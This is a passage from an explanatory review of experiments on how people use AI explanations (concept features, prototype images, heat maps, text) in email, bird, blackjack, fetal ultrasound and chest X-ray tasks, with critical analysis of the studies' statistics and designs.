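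People working without AI did about as well on the misclassified emails as people who saw the features. Bogani and colleagues found no significant difference, and their regression results imply that the unaided group was right about 66% of the time. So the features seem to have undone the harm from a wrong label without making people better at spotting the model's errors than they would be alone.

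Being able to edit the features did not improve accuracy further. Overall accuracy was 83% with or without editing, and people did no better on the emails where they made an edit (82%) than on the others (83%).

### Two species of sparrow

The bird experiment had a similar overall pattern but a different cause. The table shows both experiments. Entries marked "about" are estimates from the published averages and regression results, and the bird estimates could be off by 5 points.

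| | No AI | Label only | Visible features | Editable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emails, AI right | about 79% | about 88% | about 87% | about 88% |
| Emails, AI wrong | about 66% | 55% | 68% | about 63% |
| All emails | 76% | 81% | 83% | 83% |
| Birds, AI right | 74% | 85% | 90% | 89% |
| Birds, AI wrong | about 69% | about 55% | about 50% | 60% |
| All birds | 73% | 79% | 82% | 83% |

People identified significantly more birds when they could see or edit the AI's detected features than they did without AI. Seeing only the AI's label didn't produce a significant gain, but the three groups with AI didn't differ significantly from one another.

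The significant gains over no AI came entirely from birds the model labeled correctly. On the misclassified birds, all three groups with AI scored lower than the unaided group, though not significantly. If seeing the features had any effect beyond that of the label, it made people more willing to accept correct labels.

The detected features may not have caused even the extra 5 points on correctly labeled birds. Before starting, everyone saw three example photographs of each species, but only the groups with features also read a list of what to look for. The list explained, for example, that a striped chest points to a Savannah sparrow and a yellow or orange eyebrow to a Le Conte's sparrow. This short lesson in telling the birds apart could account for the gain. The email experiment has the same problem. A fairer comparison would give everyone the list and then show the model's detected features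 to only some of them.

The model's errors on the misclassified birds should have been easy to trace. When Bogani and colleagues gave the model's final stage the true features of 59 test birds, it named all 59 correctly, so its mistakes on those birds all came from wrongly detected features. The photographs in the experiment also showed every feature clearly. Correcting all six features would almost certainly have made the right species appear on the screen, yet people who could edit them still got 40% of the misclassified birds wrong.

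### Which features people edited

People edited wrongly detected features more often than correctly detected ones:

| | Wrong features edited | Correct features edited | People who never edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emails | 22% | 9% | 31 of 87 (36%) |
| Birds | 33% | 5% | 30 of 86 (35%) |

The instructions asked people to fix wrong features even when they agreed with the label, so the third who never edited any skipped part of the task. Those who edited at least once changed about 34% of the wrong features in emails and 51% in birds, though some may have noticed errors that they didn't click on.

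Most email edits probably changed a feature that was already correct, although the edit rates look selective in both experiments. Participants edited 22% of the wrong features and 9% of the correct ones, so corrections would outnumber mistaken edits only if more than 29% of the features were wrong. The published precision and recall figures for the email model imply that it got about 10% of features wrong on test emails. That share was probably higher in the experiment, which included extra misclassified emails, but it would have had to nearly triple to reach 29%.

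For birds, corrections outnumber mistaken edits if more than 13% of the features are wrong. The bird model got about 38% wrong on its test photographs, including some features that were hidden from view, so most bird edits were probably corrections. This may be why accuracy was higher on birds with at least one edit (88%) than on birds with none (79%). Edits made no such difference for emails.

The correct labels for the emails are debatable, though. Two of the researchers independently labeled the features of the study's emails and bird photographs, and they agreed on 90% of the bird features but only 74% of the email features. Whether a message has an "operational tone" is partly a matter of opinion, so many of the apparently mistaken edits may have been reasonable disagreements with the dataset.

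Editing may help in a different way, by stopping people from abandoning a correct label because of a wrong feature. In an exploratory analysis of correctly labeled birds, each wrong feature multiplied the odds of a right answer by 0.72 when people could see the features but not edit them. Starting from 90%, one wrong feature would lower accuracy to about 87%, and two to about 82%. People who could edit showed no such decline. Perhaps they corrected the feature, saw that the label stayed the same, and kept it.

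An optometrist at Moorfields could not run that check on a trace of membrane. But the evidence is weak, because neither trend was significant by itself and the difference between them was barely significant (p = 0.042).

### Active editors and self-selection

Bogani and colleagues also analyzed the bird results without the 30 people who never edited. Accuracy in the editing group rose from 83% to 86%, significantly above the 79% for people who saw only the label (p = 0.049). They attribute the improvement mainly to greater resistance to the model's errors, because accuracy on birds the model misclassified rose from 60% to 65%.

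The 60% is the average for everyone who could edit, including the 56 people who did. The 5-point difference between those 56 and the whole group therefore doesn't measure what editing adds to a label. The two groups' averages imply that the 30 people who could edit but didn't were right on about 51% of the misclassified birds and 85% of the rest. People who saw only the label did roughly as well, scoring about 55% and 85%.

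Most of the improvement came from correctly labeled birds. Accuracy on them rose by 2 points, from 89% to 91%, and contributed 1.6 points to the total. Accuracy on misclassified birds rose by 5 points, but they made up only a fifth of the items, so they contributed 1 point. In a direct comparison of active editors with label-only users, the difference was significant for correctly labeled birds but not for misclassified ones.

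Removing non-editors also makes the comparison unfair. People who click on features are probably more careful than people who don't, and they might have done better with any kind of help. The label-only group had careless people too, but the researchers couldn't identify them because they had nothing to click on. Suppose the least careful 35% of that group scored 71% (an invented figure). Removing them would raise the group's accuracy from 79% to about 83% and eliminate more than half of the active editors' advantage.

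Bogani and colleagues acknowledge this problem but doubt that it explains the whole result, since removing non-editors from the email experiment produced a smaller improvement. Relative to people without AI, the odds of a right answer rose by about 24% in the email experiment and 36% in the bird experiment. Carefulness might also matter more for noticing the color of a sparrow's eyebrow than for judging an email's tone.

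In the bird experiment, the researchers excluded 38 people from the label-only group for failing attention checks but only 9 from the editing group. The remaining label-only users may therefore have been unusually attentive, which would have put the editing group at a disadvantage in the comparison. When each person's edited and unedited birds were compared, people did better on the ones they edited. Stable differences in carefulness between people can't explain that result, but people may have paid more attention to the birds they edited. An experiment could settle this by requiring one group to review every feature before answering and comparing everyone in that group with everyone in the label-only group.

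### Blackjack with a good model and a worse one

In a companion study, Furby and colleagues varied the AI's accuracy. They recruited 104 people, mostly university staff and students, to play 15 games of blackjack. In all but the first game, a concept bottleneck model suggested a move based on a picture of the cards. Its features included the total of the player's hand and the dealer's first card. The researchers counted a move as right if it matched a published strategy guide.

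One model suggested the right move for 98.9% of test pictures and the other for 81.3%. The researchers had trained the weaker model on a deck with differently designed aces and sevens, so it had trouble with the standard ones. It still identified 96.4% of features correctly, but a single misread card can change the hand's total and therefore the best move.

| Share of moves that were right | Accurate model | Less accurate model |
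|---|---|---|
| Suggested move only | 84.6% | 78.1% |
| Visible features | 91.0% | 81.4% |
| Editable features, players who edited | 83.8% | 84.3% |
| Editable features, players who did not | 86.6% | 75.7% |

Seeing the features improved play with both models. The combined gain was significant only on a one-tailed test (p = 0.042), which checks for improvement but not harm. Only 13 players per model received each kind of help.

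With the accurate model, players who could edit the features did worse than those who could only see them, whether or not they made any edits. With the less accurate model, players who made edits did better than everyone else in the table, but self-selection is a problem here too. The average for all players with editable features is between 75.7% and 84.3%, depending on how many made edits, so it could be above or below the 81.4% for players who could only see the features. Other groups, which had heat maps as well as editing, scored between 83.4% and 86.6%, with no clear pattern. Overall, Furby and colleagues found no significant benefit from editing.

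The edits tended to make the accurate model's suggestions worse, but the less accurate model's suggestions were as good or better after editing. The break-even formula would predict this difference.

In games with edits, players agreed with the model's first suggestion 76.7% of the time and its last one 83.3% of the time. Furby and colleagues take the increase as a sign of greater trust, which they warn can become overtrust. But agreement could also rise because players who had already chosen a move adjusted the sliders until the model suggested it.

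### The three proposed conditions

Bogani and colleagues conclude that concept bottleneck models are most likely to help when people are uncertain about the task, the features are clear and objective, and people actively use the editing tools. They base the first two conditions on a comparison of their experiments, in which people were less confident about the birds than about the emails and the bird features were less open to interpretation.

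The two experiments can't show which difference mattered, because the birds were both less familiar and easier to describe than the emails. Unaided, people classified birds almost as accurately as emails (73% versus 76%). The results for catching errors went the opposite way. Visible features helped with misclassified emails, where the task was familiar and the features were vague, but not with misclassified birds.

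Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) provide better evidence for both conditions because they varied them separately in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. They asked lay people to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was wrong 20% of the time. Some people also saw the AI's route highlighted, and this route passed through a wall when the AI was wrong.

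In small and medium mazes, people accepted wrong suggestions about as often with the highlighted route as without it. In the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50 squares, the route led people to accept fewer wrong suggestions and raised their overall accuracy. Following a drawn line takes far less work than solving a maze that large, but it saves little effort in a small maze.

The route also had to be easy to check. Written directions ("left, up, right") didn't reduce the number of wrong suggestions people accepted, even in the largest mazes. When the line turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody in a group of 15 accepted a wrong suggestion, but the group was small and the color change practically marked the error for them. A clinical display can do the same only if the software has already detected that something is wrong.

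The maze results therefore support a more specific version of the first two conditions, in which checking the intermediate output has to be much easier than doing the task alone. The mazes are also an ideal case, because a wrong suggestion always came with a visible error, and a line through a wall is never acceptable, whereas a small pocket of fluid on a retinal map may be.

The third condition has the least support. Neither lay study found a significant overall benefit from editing the features compared with only seeing them. *Allowing humans to interactively guide machines where to look* (2024) also describes an experiment in which 18 machine-learning experts judged whether an image classifier was right. They were correct 72.68% of the time with a fixed explanation and 73.57% when they could direct the model's attention to different parts of the image and get a new prediction.

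Payment may affect whether people check at all. In another maze experiment, Vasconcelos and colleagues found that people accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a right answer earned 50 cents instead of one cent. Clinicians have stronger reasons to be right than either bonus, but checking takes time they could spend on other patients.

### From lay people to clinicians

Part of the benefit in the bird experiment may have come from participants learning which features distinguish the species. A dermatologist already knows what an ulcer or a scar suggests, so she has less to learn from a list of detected features. But she can also recognize a wrongly detected feature more reliably, so she could be better at catching errors than the lay participants were.

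The lay tasks also had only two possible answers, so anyone who rejected a wrong label automatically gave the right one, whereas the Moorfields optometrists had ten diagnoses to choose from. Participants had only six features to check, compared with 22 in the dermatology study. The researchers removed senders' addresses from the emails to give people fewer clues that the model didn't use. Clinicians, by contrast, have the patient's history and other tests, which may expose errors that the displayed features would not.

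Training can change how people respond to advice even when it doesn't make them better at the task. In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) had 47 trained tutors and 48 lay people judge whether a tutor had praised a student effectively. Without AI, the two groups were about equally accurate. They then saw labels from an AI that was right 80% of the time. The tutors followed 66% of the wrong labels and the lay people 76%. But the published accuracy figures imply that the tutors rejected about 21% of the correct labels, compared with 13% for the lay people. Overall, the tutors were slightly less accurate.

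If clinicians respond in the same way, they will catch more errors than lay people but also lose more correct advice. Evidence from medicine supports at least the first part. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared lay people with clinicians who used an AI that explained its skin diagnoses in plain language. According to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account of the research from Columbia University's DBMI, the explanations were much less persuasive to people with more clinical training, but still had some effect on them.

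## Fetal ultrasound: example images behind an estimate of gestational age

The skin-lesion and sparrow models named the features they detected. An AI can instead show *prototypes*, examples from its training images that resemble parts of the new scan. *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) tested such a display with nine sonographers and one trainee obstetrician. They estimated gestational age, or how far a pregnancy has progressed, from ultrasound images of the fetal head.

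Sonographers normally measure the head and other structures and compare the results with a growth chart. The chart assumes a fetus of average size, so late in pregnancy the margin of error is at least two weeks either way, according to *Machine learning for accurate estimation of fetal gestational age based on ultrasound*. In the experiment, participants had to judge the age by eye, which they are not trained to do.

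### From matching patches to an age

The model divides the period from 13 to 42 weeks into 13 ranges, most of them about two weeks wide. A neural network turns the scan into a grid of 49 patches and describes each patch with 128 numbers. A prototype is a description of the same kind, taken from a patch of a training image. For each of its 34 prototypes, the model finds the most similar patch in the new scan. It then computes a score for every age range:

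score = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w₃₄s₃₄

Here s is the similarity of a prototype's best match, and w is how strongly that prototype counts toward the range. The range with the highest score becomes the estimate.

The participants saw the four prototypes that contributed most to the model's estimate. A heat map and a box marked the matching area in both the training image and the new scan. The model computes its estimate from the similarities between the scan and the prototypes, so these are a true intermediate output, unlike similar cases that a tool retrieves for comparison.

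The display was incomplete, though. Nicolson and colleagues calculated that the four prototypes accounted for 78.5% of the model's output on average. The prototypes also don't show why a neighboring range scored lower. If the range of 28 to 30 weeks scored 10.0 and the range of 30 to 32 weeks scored 9.8 (invented figures), the four examples would show where most of the 10.0 came from, but not how close the model was to giving an older estimate.

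### What "looks similar" leaves open

A sonographer can check whether the two boxes contain the same part of the head and whether the image is clear there. A visible mismatch is a reason for doubt. One participant complained that a box sometimes marked the back of the skull and sometimes the frontal bone, although the head in the new scan was in a different position.

A good match is harder to assess, because the display doesn't show how the patches are alike. They might share the thickness of the bone, a fold of the brain or just a level of brightness. By contrast, a head circumference of 280 mm is specific enough for a sonographer to check by measuring again. Named features are also specific enough to check. *Explainable fetal ultrasound quality assessment with progressive concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes a model that maps the structures in a scan, derives named properties from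 the map, and then judges the quality of the scan. A user can disagree with a particular outline or property.

The patches can also be truly alike when the estimated age is wrong. The model's training images came from healthy pregnancies, while the study images came from a group that included women at high risk of fetal growth restriction. A small fetus at 32 weeks might closely resemble a healthy one at 30. Every comparison would then look convincing, but the estimate would be two weeks too low.

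The example images could also lead a sonographer to reject a good estimate. Another participant couldn't understand why some examples came from "gestations completely different" from the scan. Nicolson and colleagues had deliberately allowed a prototype to count toward several age ranges, since neighboring ages share many features, so an example from another age may be a normal part of how the model works.

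### Three rounds with the same images

Each participant estimated gestational age from 65 images three times, with at least 24 hours between rounds. They worked alone in the first round, saw the model's predicted range in the second, and saw the prediction with the four examples in the third.

| | No AI | Prediction | Prediction and examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error | 23.5 days | 15.7 days | 14.3 days |
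| Estimates within the model's range | 35% | 70% | 73% |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 3.18 | 3.33 | 3.39 |

Mean absolute error is the average absolute difference between the estimated and true gestational age. The prediction reduced it by 7.8 days (p = 0.008). The example images reduced it by another 1.4 days, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.6).

The test behind that second p-value treats the two rounds as if different people had taken part. A paired test, which compares each person with themselves, is usually more sensitive. For the ten individual changes in the paper, it gives a p-value of about 0.35 and a 95% confidence interval from an improvement of 4.5 days to a worsening of 1.7 days. So the examples could have helped a fair amount or done slight harm.

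The model's error on these images was 9.4 days, so the participants would have done better by copying its estimates every time. They spent an average of 19.6 seconds on each image with the examples and 17.2 seconds without them. The difference was not significant, and 2.4 seconds is very little time to compare four pairs of patches, so some participants probably only glanced at the examples.

### A measure of appropriate reliance

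The *weight of advice* measures how far a person moves toward the AI's number. If p₁ is the person's estimate without AI, p₂ the estimate with it, and m the model's estimate, then

weight of advice = (p₁ − p₂) / (p₁ − m).

A sonographer who first estimates 220 days, sees the model's estimate of 206 and changes her answer to 210 has moved 10 of the 14 days toward the model's estimate, a weight of 0.71. The participants' average weight was also 0.71 with the example images, compared with 0.65 without them (p = 0.58 for the difference).

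Moving toward the model is only sensible if the model is more accurate. Nicolson and colleagues therefore ask two questions about each estimate, with y as the true age:

- Did the person rely on the model? Yes, if |p₂ − m| < |p₁ − m|.
- Was the model better than the person alone? Yes, if |m − y| < |p₁ − y|.

Reliance is *appropriate* when both answers are yes or both are no. Relying on a model that was not better is over-reliance, and failing to rely on a better one is under-reliance. In the following invented cases, the true age is always 200 days:

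| Alone | Model | With AI | Model better? | Relied on it? | Result | Final error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 220 | 206 | 210 | Yes | Yes | Appropriate | 10 days |
| 220 | 206 | 222 | Yes | No | Under-reliance | 22 days |
| 204 | 214 | 208 | No | Yes | Over-reliance | 8 days |
| 190 | 212 | 201 | No | Yes | Over-reliance | 1 day |

The last case shows a weakness of the measure. The sonographer's estimate was 10 days too low and the model's was 12 days too high. Combining them gave an almost perfect answer, but the measure counts combining them as over-reliance. Nicolson and colleagues say they are judging whether the behavior was justified, not whether the estimate improved. Even so, averaging two imperfect estimates is often justified, especially when they err in opposite directions.

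Appropriate reliance was 65.8% with the prediction alone and 69.2% with the examples (p = 0.3). Neither figure shows that participants could tell good predictions from bad ones, because someone who always copied the model would score about the percentage of images on which the model was closer to the truth. That percentage was probably large, since the model's average error was 9.4 days and the participants' was 23.5. With the examples, under-reliance was about twice as common as over-reliance, so participants mainly erred by ignoring predictions that were better than their own estimates.

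### Who improved and who got worse

Six participants had a lower average error with the examples than with the prediction alone, and four had a higher one. The changes ranged from an improvement of 7.1 days to a worsening of 4.6. The paper gives figures for how often five of the ten agreed with the model:

| Participant | Change in error | Agreement without and with examples | Opinion of the examples |
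|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −7.1 days | 49% → 98% | Improved trust and understanding |
| 1 | −7.1 days | 29% → 37% | Showed where to look, but sometimes far off |
| 4 | −1.1 days | 100% → 100% | Helped |
| 6 | +0.4 days | 100% → 100% | Not particularly useful |
| 8 | +4.4 days | 97% → 69% | Lost interest in the model's estimates |

Participant 0 improved by accepting nearly every prediction, and participant 8 got worse by accepting fewer. Both changes are expected when the model is much more accurate than the person, and neither shows that anyone used the examples to find the model's mistakes. Participant 4 found the examples helpful but, like participant 6, always chose an age within the model's range. Neither of them can have corrected a prediction that was off by more than the width of that range.

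Participants who called the examples helpful tended to improve more (r = −0.74, p = 0.014; negative because error fell as agreement that the examples were helpful rose). Nicolson and colleagues suggest that people knew when the examples were helping them. That would be useful, since doctors' opinions of an explanation have often been a poor guide to its effect.

But this was one of 47 factors that Nicolson and colleagues tested. Three were significant, and chance alone would produce about two. All three were participants' opinions of the examples, which makes chance a less likely explanation. However, participants gave those opinions after the last round, so nobody could have used them to decide who should see the examples.

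Neither trust nor experience significantly predicted the effect. The correlation with the change in error was 0.26 for trust in the model before seeing the examples and −0.37 for years of experience. But with ten people, a correlation has to reach about 0.63 to be significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate influence of experience.

A participant's error before seeing the examples may be a better predictor. The published standard deviations imply a correlation of about −0.8 between a person's error in the second round and the change in the third. People with large errors had mostly been ignoring the model and could improve just by following it more, while those who already followed it had little to gain. Part of the correlation is also due to chance, because someone who does unusually badly in one round will tend to do better in the next.

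Average trust in the model did not rise. Agreement with "I trust the algorithm" went from 3.3 to 3.0 on a five-point scale, and agreement with "I distrust the algorithm" went from 2.5 to 3.1, though neither change was significant. Participants' confidence in their own estimates rose slightly but significantly (p = 0.014), possibly because they were judging the same images for the third time.

### Ten readers in a fixed order

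The fixed order makes it impossible to separate the effect of the examples from that of practice. Practice is unlikely to explain most of the 7.8-day gain from the prediction, because the share of estimates within the model's range doubled at the same time, but it could explain all of the further 1.4-day gain. Participants also had another day to decide how much to trust the model, so participant 0 might have started accepting its predictions even without the examples. A fairer design would show the examples to half of the participants in the second round and to the other half in the third.

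Ten people are enough to detect a large average effect like that of the prediction, but not a small one. Given how much the individual changes varied, a study would need roughly 80 participants for an 80% chance of detecting an average improvement of 1.4 days. A pilot by the same team, *Clinically Validating Explanations for Fetal Brain Ultrasound* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2022), had planned for 30 participants. Its single clinician's error fell from 23.3 days to 9.2 with the prediction and by another 0.8 with the examples. That clinician gained almost twice as much from the prediction as the later participants did on average, which shows that one clinician's results can be misleading.

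Individual results also vary by chance. If a person's error on an image typically changed by 15 days between rounds (an invented figure), their average over 65 images would shift by about 2 days by chance alone. Changes of 0.4 or 1.2 days are not evidence that the examples made anyone less accurate. Changes of 4 to 7 days are probably too large to be chance alone, but the order of the rounds leaves their cause uncertain.

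### Catching an error in a number

Nearly every numerical estimate is wrong by some amount, so calculating a catch rate requires cutoffs. For example, researchers could count the model as wrong when it is off by more than 14 days, and count the error as caught when the participant's final estimate is within 7 days of the truth. Nicolson and colleagues did not report results this way, and neither a catch rate nor a correct-advice loss can be calculated from their averages.

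The model's errors averaged 9.4 days with a standard deviation of 14.4 days, so a few must have been very large. But if a participant reduced one 60-day error to 30 days, their average error over 65 images would fall by less than half a day.

Rejecting a wrong estimate also doesn't reveal the right one, whereas rejecting one of two sparrow species leaves only the other. A sonographer who sees a box on the wrong part of the skull still can't tell whether the estimate is too high or too low, or by how much. If she then estimates the age by eye, she may replace an error of 15 days with one of 23. In a clinic, she could instead measure the head to get an independent estimate to compare with the model's.

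### Heart structures, named findings and confidence scores

Sakai, Komatsu and colleagues (2022) also tested a display based on anatomy in *Medical Professional Enhancement Using Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Fetal Cardiac Ultrasound Screening*. Twenty-seven examiners judged 40 videos for heart defects, first alone and then with AI. The software looked for 18 structures, such as valves and vessels, in each frame and condensed the results into a looping line on a graph. The line covers a smaller area when expected structures are missing. Examiners saw the line and an abnormality score.

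Examiners improved at every level of experience. The residents' average AUROC (0.5 is guessing) rose from 0.616 to 0.748, though the AI alone scored 0.861. Nobody saw the score without the line, so the study doesn't show whether the line helped. The line is also harder to check than the detections behind it. A gap in the line suggests an abnormality, but an examiner would need the list of structures to know which one to look for.

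Named findings are easier to check, but doctors still miss most of the AI's errors. *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study* (Morisset, Logé-Munerel and colleagues, 2026) had 13 physicians read 750 images with and without software that reports eight specific findings, such as a missing corpus callosum, the band that connects the two halves of the brain. Some of the paper's authors are from the software's maker. The physicians detected 88.5% of abnormal findings with the software and 54.2% without it, and they raised fewer false alarms with it. When the software was wrong, they corrected about 24% of its false alarms and 30% of its misses. The paper doesn't report how they did on those images without AI, so they may have made some of the remaining errors anyway.

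*Interaction between clinicians and artificial intelligence to detect fetal atrioventricular septal defects* (Day, Mathew and colleagues, 2024) is the best-controlled comparison in fetal ultrasound, and it tested heat maps and confidence scores. Ten clinicians at a specialist heart unit looked for a defect in the center of the heart. Each saw the same 500 images in four formats, in random order, which avoids the order effects of a fixed sequence.

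| Accuracy | AI right | AI wrong | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 86.5% | 76.1% | 84.4% |
| AI's label | 90.8% | 69.3% | 86.5% |
| Label and confidence score | 90.1% | 64.9% | 85.0% |
| Label, confidence score and heat map | 90.7% | 66.4% | 85.8% |

(The paper prints 64.4% for the heat map when the AI was wrong, but its confidence interval and its separate figures for normal and abnormal hearts both imply 66.4%.)

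Day and colleagues conclude that the confidence score and the heat map each made clinicians more likely to accept wrong labels. But the format with the heat map also included the score, and accuracy was slightly higher with both than with the score alone. The score therefore seems to have caused the harm, while the heat map made little difference. Compared with the label alone, showing both lowered the catch rate by 2.9 points and brought no gain when the AI was right, so it would not have helped at any AI error rate.

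## Chest X-rays: heat maps and marked regions

Heat maps made little difference in the fetal heart study, but they are the most common kind of explanation in medical imaging. Experiments with chest X-rays have tested them under harder conditions, including cases where the heat map showed the AI relying on bone to diagnose a lung disease.

### How software makes a heat map

Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024), in *Fool Me Once?*, used a popular method called Grad-CAM to make heat maps for a chest X-ray model. It works in four steps:

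1. The network converts the X-ray into a 7 × 7 grid. For each square, it computes 1,024 numbers, each measuring how strongly some learned visual pattern appears there.
2. For one diagnosis, such as pneumonia, the software calculates how much the model's score would change if each number rose slightly. Averaging over the 49 squares gives each pattern a single weight.
3. For each square, the software multiplies the strength of every pattern by its weight and adds up the results.
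4. It sets negative totals to zero, stretches the grid to the size of the X-ray and colors the squares with the highest totals.

A made-up network might use only two patterns, a hazy texture with a weight of 0.5 and clear lung with a weight of −0.2. A square that scores 4 for haze and 1 for clear lung gets 0.5 × 4 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.8, so the heat map colors it. A square that scores 1 for haze and 5 for clear lung gets 0.5 × 1 − 0.2 × 5 = −0.5, which becomes zero, so it stays uncolored.

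The patterns in a real network have no names, so a doctor can see that something in the first square raised the pneumonia score, but not what it was. The map doesn't show the evidence against pneumonia in the second square. Software also usually scales the colors to each map's maximum, so a barely positive score can produce as bright a patch as a very high one. The grid is also coarse, with each row of squares covering 6 cm of an X-ray 42 cm tall.

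A heat map can highlight diseased lung even when the AI's diagnosis is wrong. Pneumonia, collapsed lung tissue and bleeding into the air sacs can all make part of a lung look cloudy, and a heat map for any of them could reasonably highlight the same patch. In one of Kayser and colleagues' cases, the AI wrongly suggested bleeding. Radiologists still rated its explanations as largely correct, and the explanations led participants to agree with the wrong diagnosis.

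A mark that names a finding and its location is easier to check than a heat map. If an arrow labeled "rib fracture" points to an intact rib, a radiologist can tell that the finding is wrong without knowing anything about the model. But a correct mark isn't enough to confirm a diagnosis that depends on what the finding means, as with the pockets of fluid in the Moorfields scans.

### Models with a deliberate bias

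*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether heat maps help clinicians notice a badly flawed model. Between April 2022 and January 2023, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states judged written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. Each case included symptoms, examination findings, lab results and a chest X-ray. The clinicians estimated how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) had caused the respiratory failure, and a patient could have more than one of these conditions.

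The clinicians first judged two patients without AI, then six with an AI's predictions. The predictions came from a standard model for three of the six patients and from a deliberately biased model for the other three. A random half of the clinicians also saw heat maps.

The trial's registration, reproduced on MedPath, lists a biased model for each of the three diseases. One gave patients aged 80 or older a high pneumonia score. Another tended to diagnose heart failure in overweight people, and its explanation highlighted their body fat, according to Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023).

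Clinicians were right in 73.0% of their assessments without AI. The published changes from that baseline imply these figures with AI:

| Clinicians' accuracy | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

Biased models lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points. Heat maps recovered about 2.3 of those points, but the gain was not statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. Clinicians who recognized a biased model and ignored it would have returned to about 73% accuracy, so 11.3 points was roughly the most that a warning could restore. A moderate benefit remains possible, but it is very unlikely that the heat maps restored all the lost accuracy.

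Heat maps also came with a 1.5-point advantage when the model was sound. If clinicians had been using them to tell good predictions from bad ones, the benefit should have been much larger with the biased models.

These percentages average three assessments per patient, and a biased model may have been wrong about only one, so they are not catch rates. If accuracy on the other two stayed the same, an average fall of 11.3 points would mean a fall of about 34 points on the affected disease. According to The Hospitalist, most of the drop in accuracy came from lower specificity, meaning clinicians diagnosed diseases the patients didn't have.

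### A pneumonia score that came from bone

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* shows one of the biased cases. The researchers trained a model to predict age and presented it to clinicians as a pneumonia model. The patient did not have pneumonia. The heat map colored the collarbones, chest bones and spine on the X-ray.

Pneumonia is a lung infection, so a model that detects it should respond mainly to the lungs. Clinicians who saw the bones colored on the heat map therefore had reason to disregard the model's score. They might also have guessed that the model was estimating the patient's age, since bones lose density as people get older. With or without that guess, the sensible response was to diagnose the patient from the symptoms, lab results and X-ray, but some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia.

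A few of them might have done so without the AI, since more than a quarter of unaided assessments were wrong. But the average results make it almost certain that the biased predictions misled people and that the heat maps did little to prevent it.

Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had thought these explanations were obvious and expected participants to notice the fault. In the University of Michigan's account, she attributes the difficulty to clinicians having to understand both the explanation itself and what it conveys. Someone who doesn't know that the colors show which areas influenced the score could mistake a highlighted spine for a display error and keep trusting the prediction.

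One could object that these heat maps were a poor test of explanations in general. The fault was obvious only to clinicians who knew how to read the map. A sentence such as "this score depends mainly on the patient's age" would have required no such knowledge, and might have led many more clinicians to reject the score. Each clinician also saw only three biased predictions. A radiologist who used the same software for a month and saw the bones highlighted in patient after patient would be much more likely to work out what was wrong.

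The objection limits what follows from the experiment, but it doesn't justify relying on heat maps. Jabbour and colleagues tested a common type of explanation with a fault that was unusually easy for it to reveal. A biased model in a hospital would probably respond to both bone and lung, so its heat maps would look more reasonable. The participants were hospital clinicians who make treatment decisions, and the researchers acknowledge that other clinicians might understand the explanations better. Still, people like these participants would often use the software, and regulators were counting on their ability to spot faulty reasoning.

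### Text, heat maps and both together

Kayser and colleagues had three radiologists rate each explanation for factual correctness, separately from whether the AI's suggestion was right, so that they could compare good and bad explanations. They showed 80 chest X-rays to each of 85 doctors and medical students, who were trained to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. For each X-ray, the AI suggested one finding, and the participant judged whether it was present. The AI's suggestions were wrong 30% of the time.

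Each participant saw 20 X-rays with no explanation, 20 with a heat map, 20 with a short text and 20 with both. The text described evidence for the finding in the style of a radiology report, including its location and severity. Kayser and colleagues divided the explanations into a better-rated half and a worse-rated half, which gives four situations:

| | Better-rated explanation | Worse-rated explanation |
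|---|---|---|
| AI right | "Convincing": the AI correctly identifies pneumonia and explains it well | "Confusing": the AI correctly identifies aspiration (inhaled food or fluid) but explains it badly |
| AI wrong | "Misleading": the AI wrongly suggests bleeding but describes much of the image correctly | "Revealing": the AI wrongly suggests collapsed lung tissue and its explanation is visibly poor |

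Explanations helped most when their quality matched that of the advice, as in the "convincing" and "revealing" cases. Using a statistical model, Kayser and colleagues estimated that people in those cases were right about 77% of the time with no explanation or with text alone, 79% with a heat map alone, and 84% with both. (They give the gain from the combination as 6.3 points in one passage and 4.3 in another.) The heat map alone raised accuracy by about 2 points, close to the small gain that Jabbour and colleagues had found a year earlier. The larger gain from the combination qualifies that earlier finding, because it suggests that people can use a heat map better when text describes what they are supposed to see there.

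When quality didn't match, explanations did harm, with heat maps lowering accuracy by 4.9 points compared with no explanation. Participants couldn't know whether quality matched, because they had neither the radiologists' ratings nor the right answer.

Over all the X-rays, accuracy didn't differ significantly between the four formats, but when the AI was wrong, people scored 7.3 points lower with text alone than with text and a heat map, and 6.2 points lower than with a heat map alone. If the AI was wrong but its text was one of the better ones, people were 10.1% more likely to agree with it than if they had seen no explanation. Yet on average they ranked the text-only AI first and the heat-map AI last, and they thought the heat-map AI was 17% less accurate, although the same model had made all the suggestions.

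Kayser and colleagues conclude that text alone causes severe overreliance and that adding a heat map alleviates it. That is true of the wrong suggestions, but people also accepted more of the right ones with text alone. Suppose the text and the combination tied exactly on overall accuracy. With 30% of suggestions wrong, a 7.3-point gain on those must cancel a loss of

0.3 × 7.3 / 0.7 ≈ 3.1 points

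on the right ones. If the AI were wrong in only 10% of cases and people behaved the same way, adding the heat map would lower overall accuracy by about 2 points.

Better explanations could shrink that loss, which seems to come mostly from the "confusing" cases, where people did 5.7 points worse with both than with text alone. Kayser and colleagues also selected cases so that explanations of every quality were about equally common. Without that selection, wrong suggestions tend to come with worse explanations, so a clinic would see more of the matching cases, where the combination did best.

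People spent an average of 36 seconds on an X-ray without an explanation, 40 with a heat map and 43 with text, either alone or alongside a heat map.

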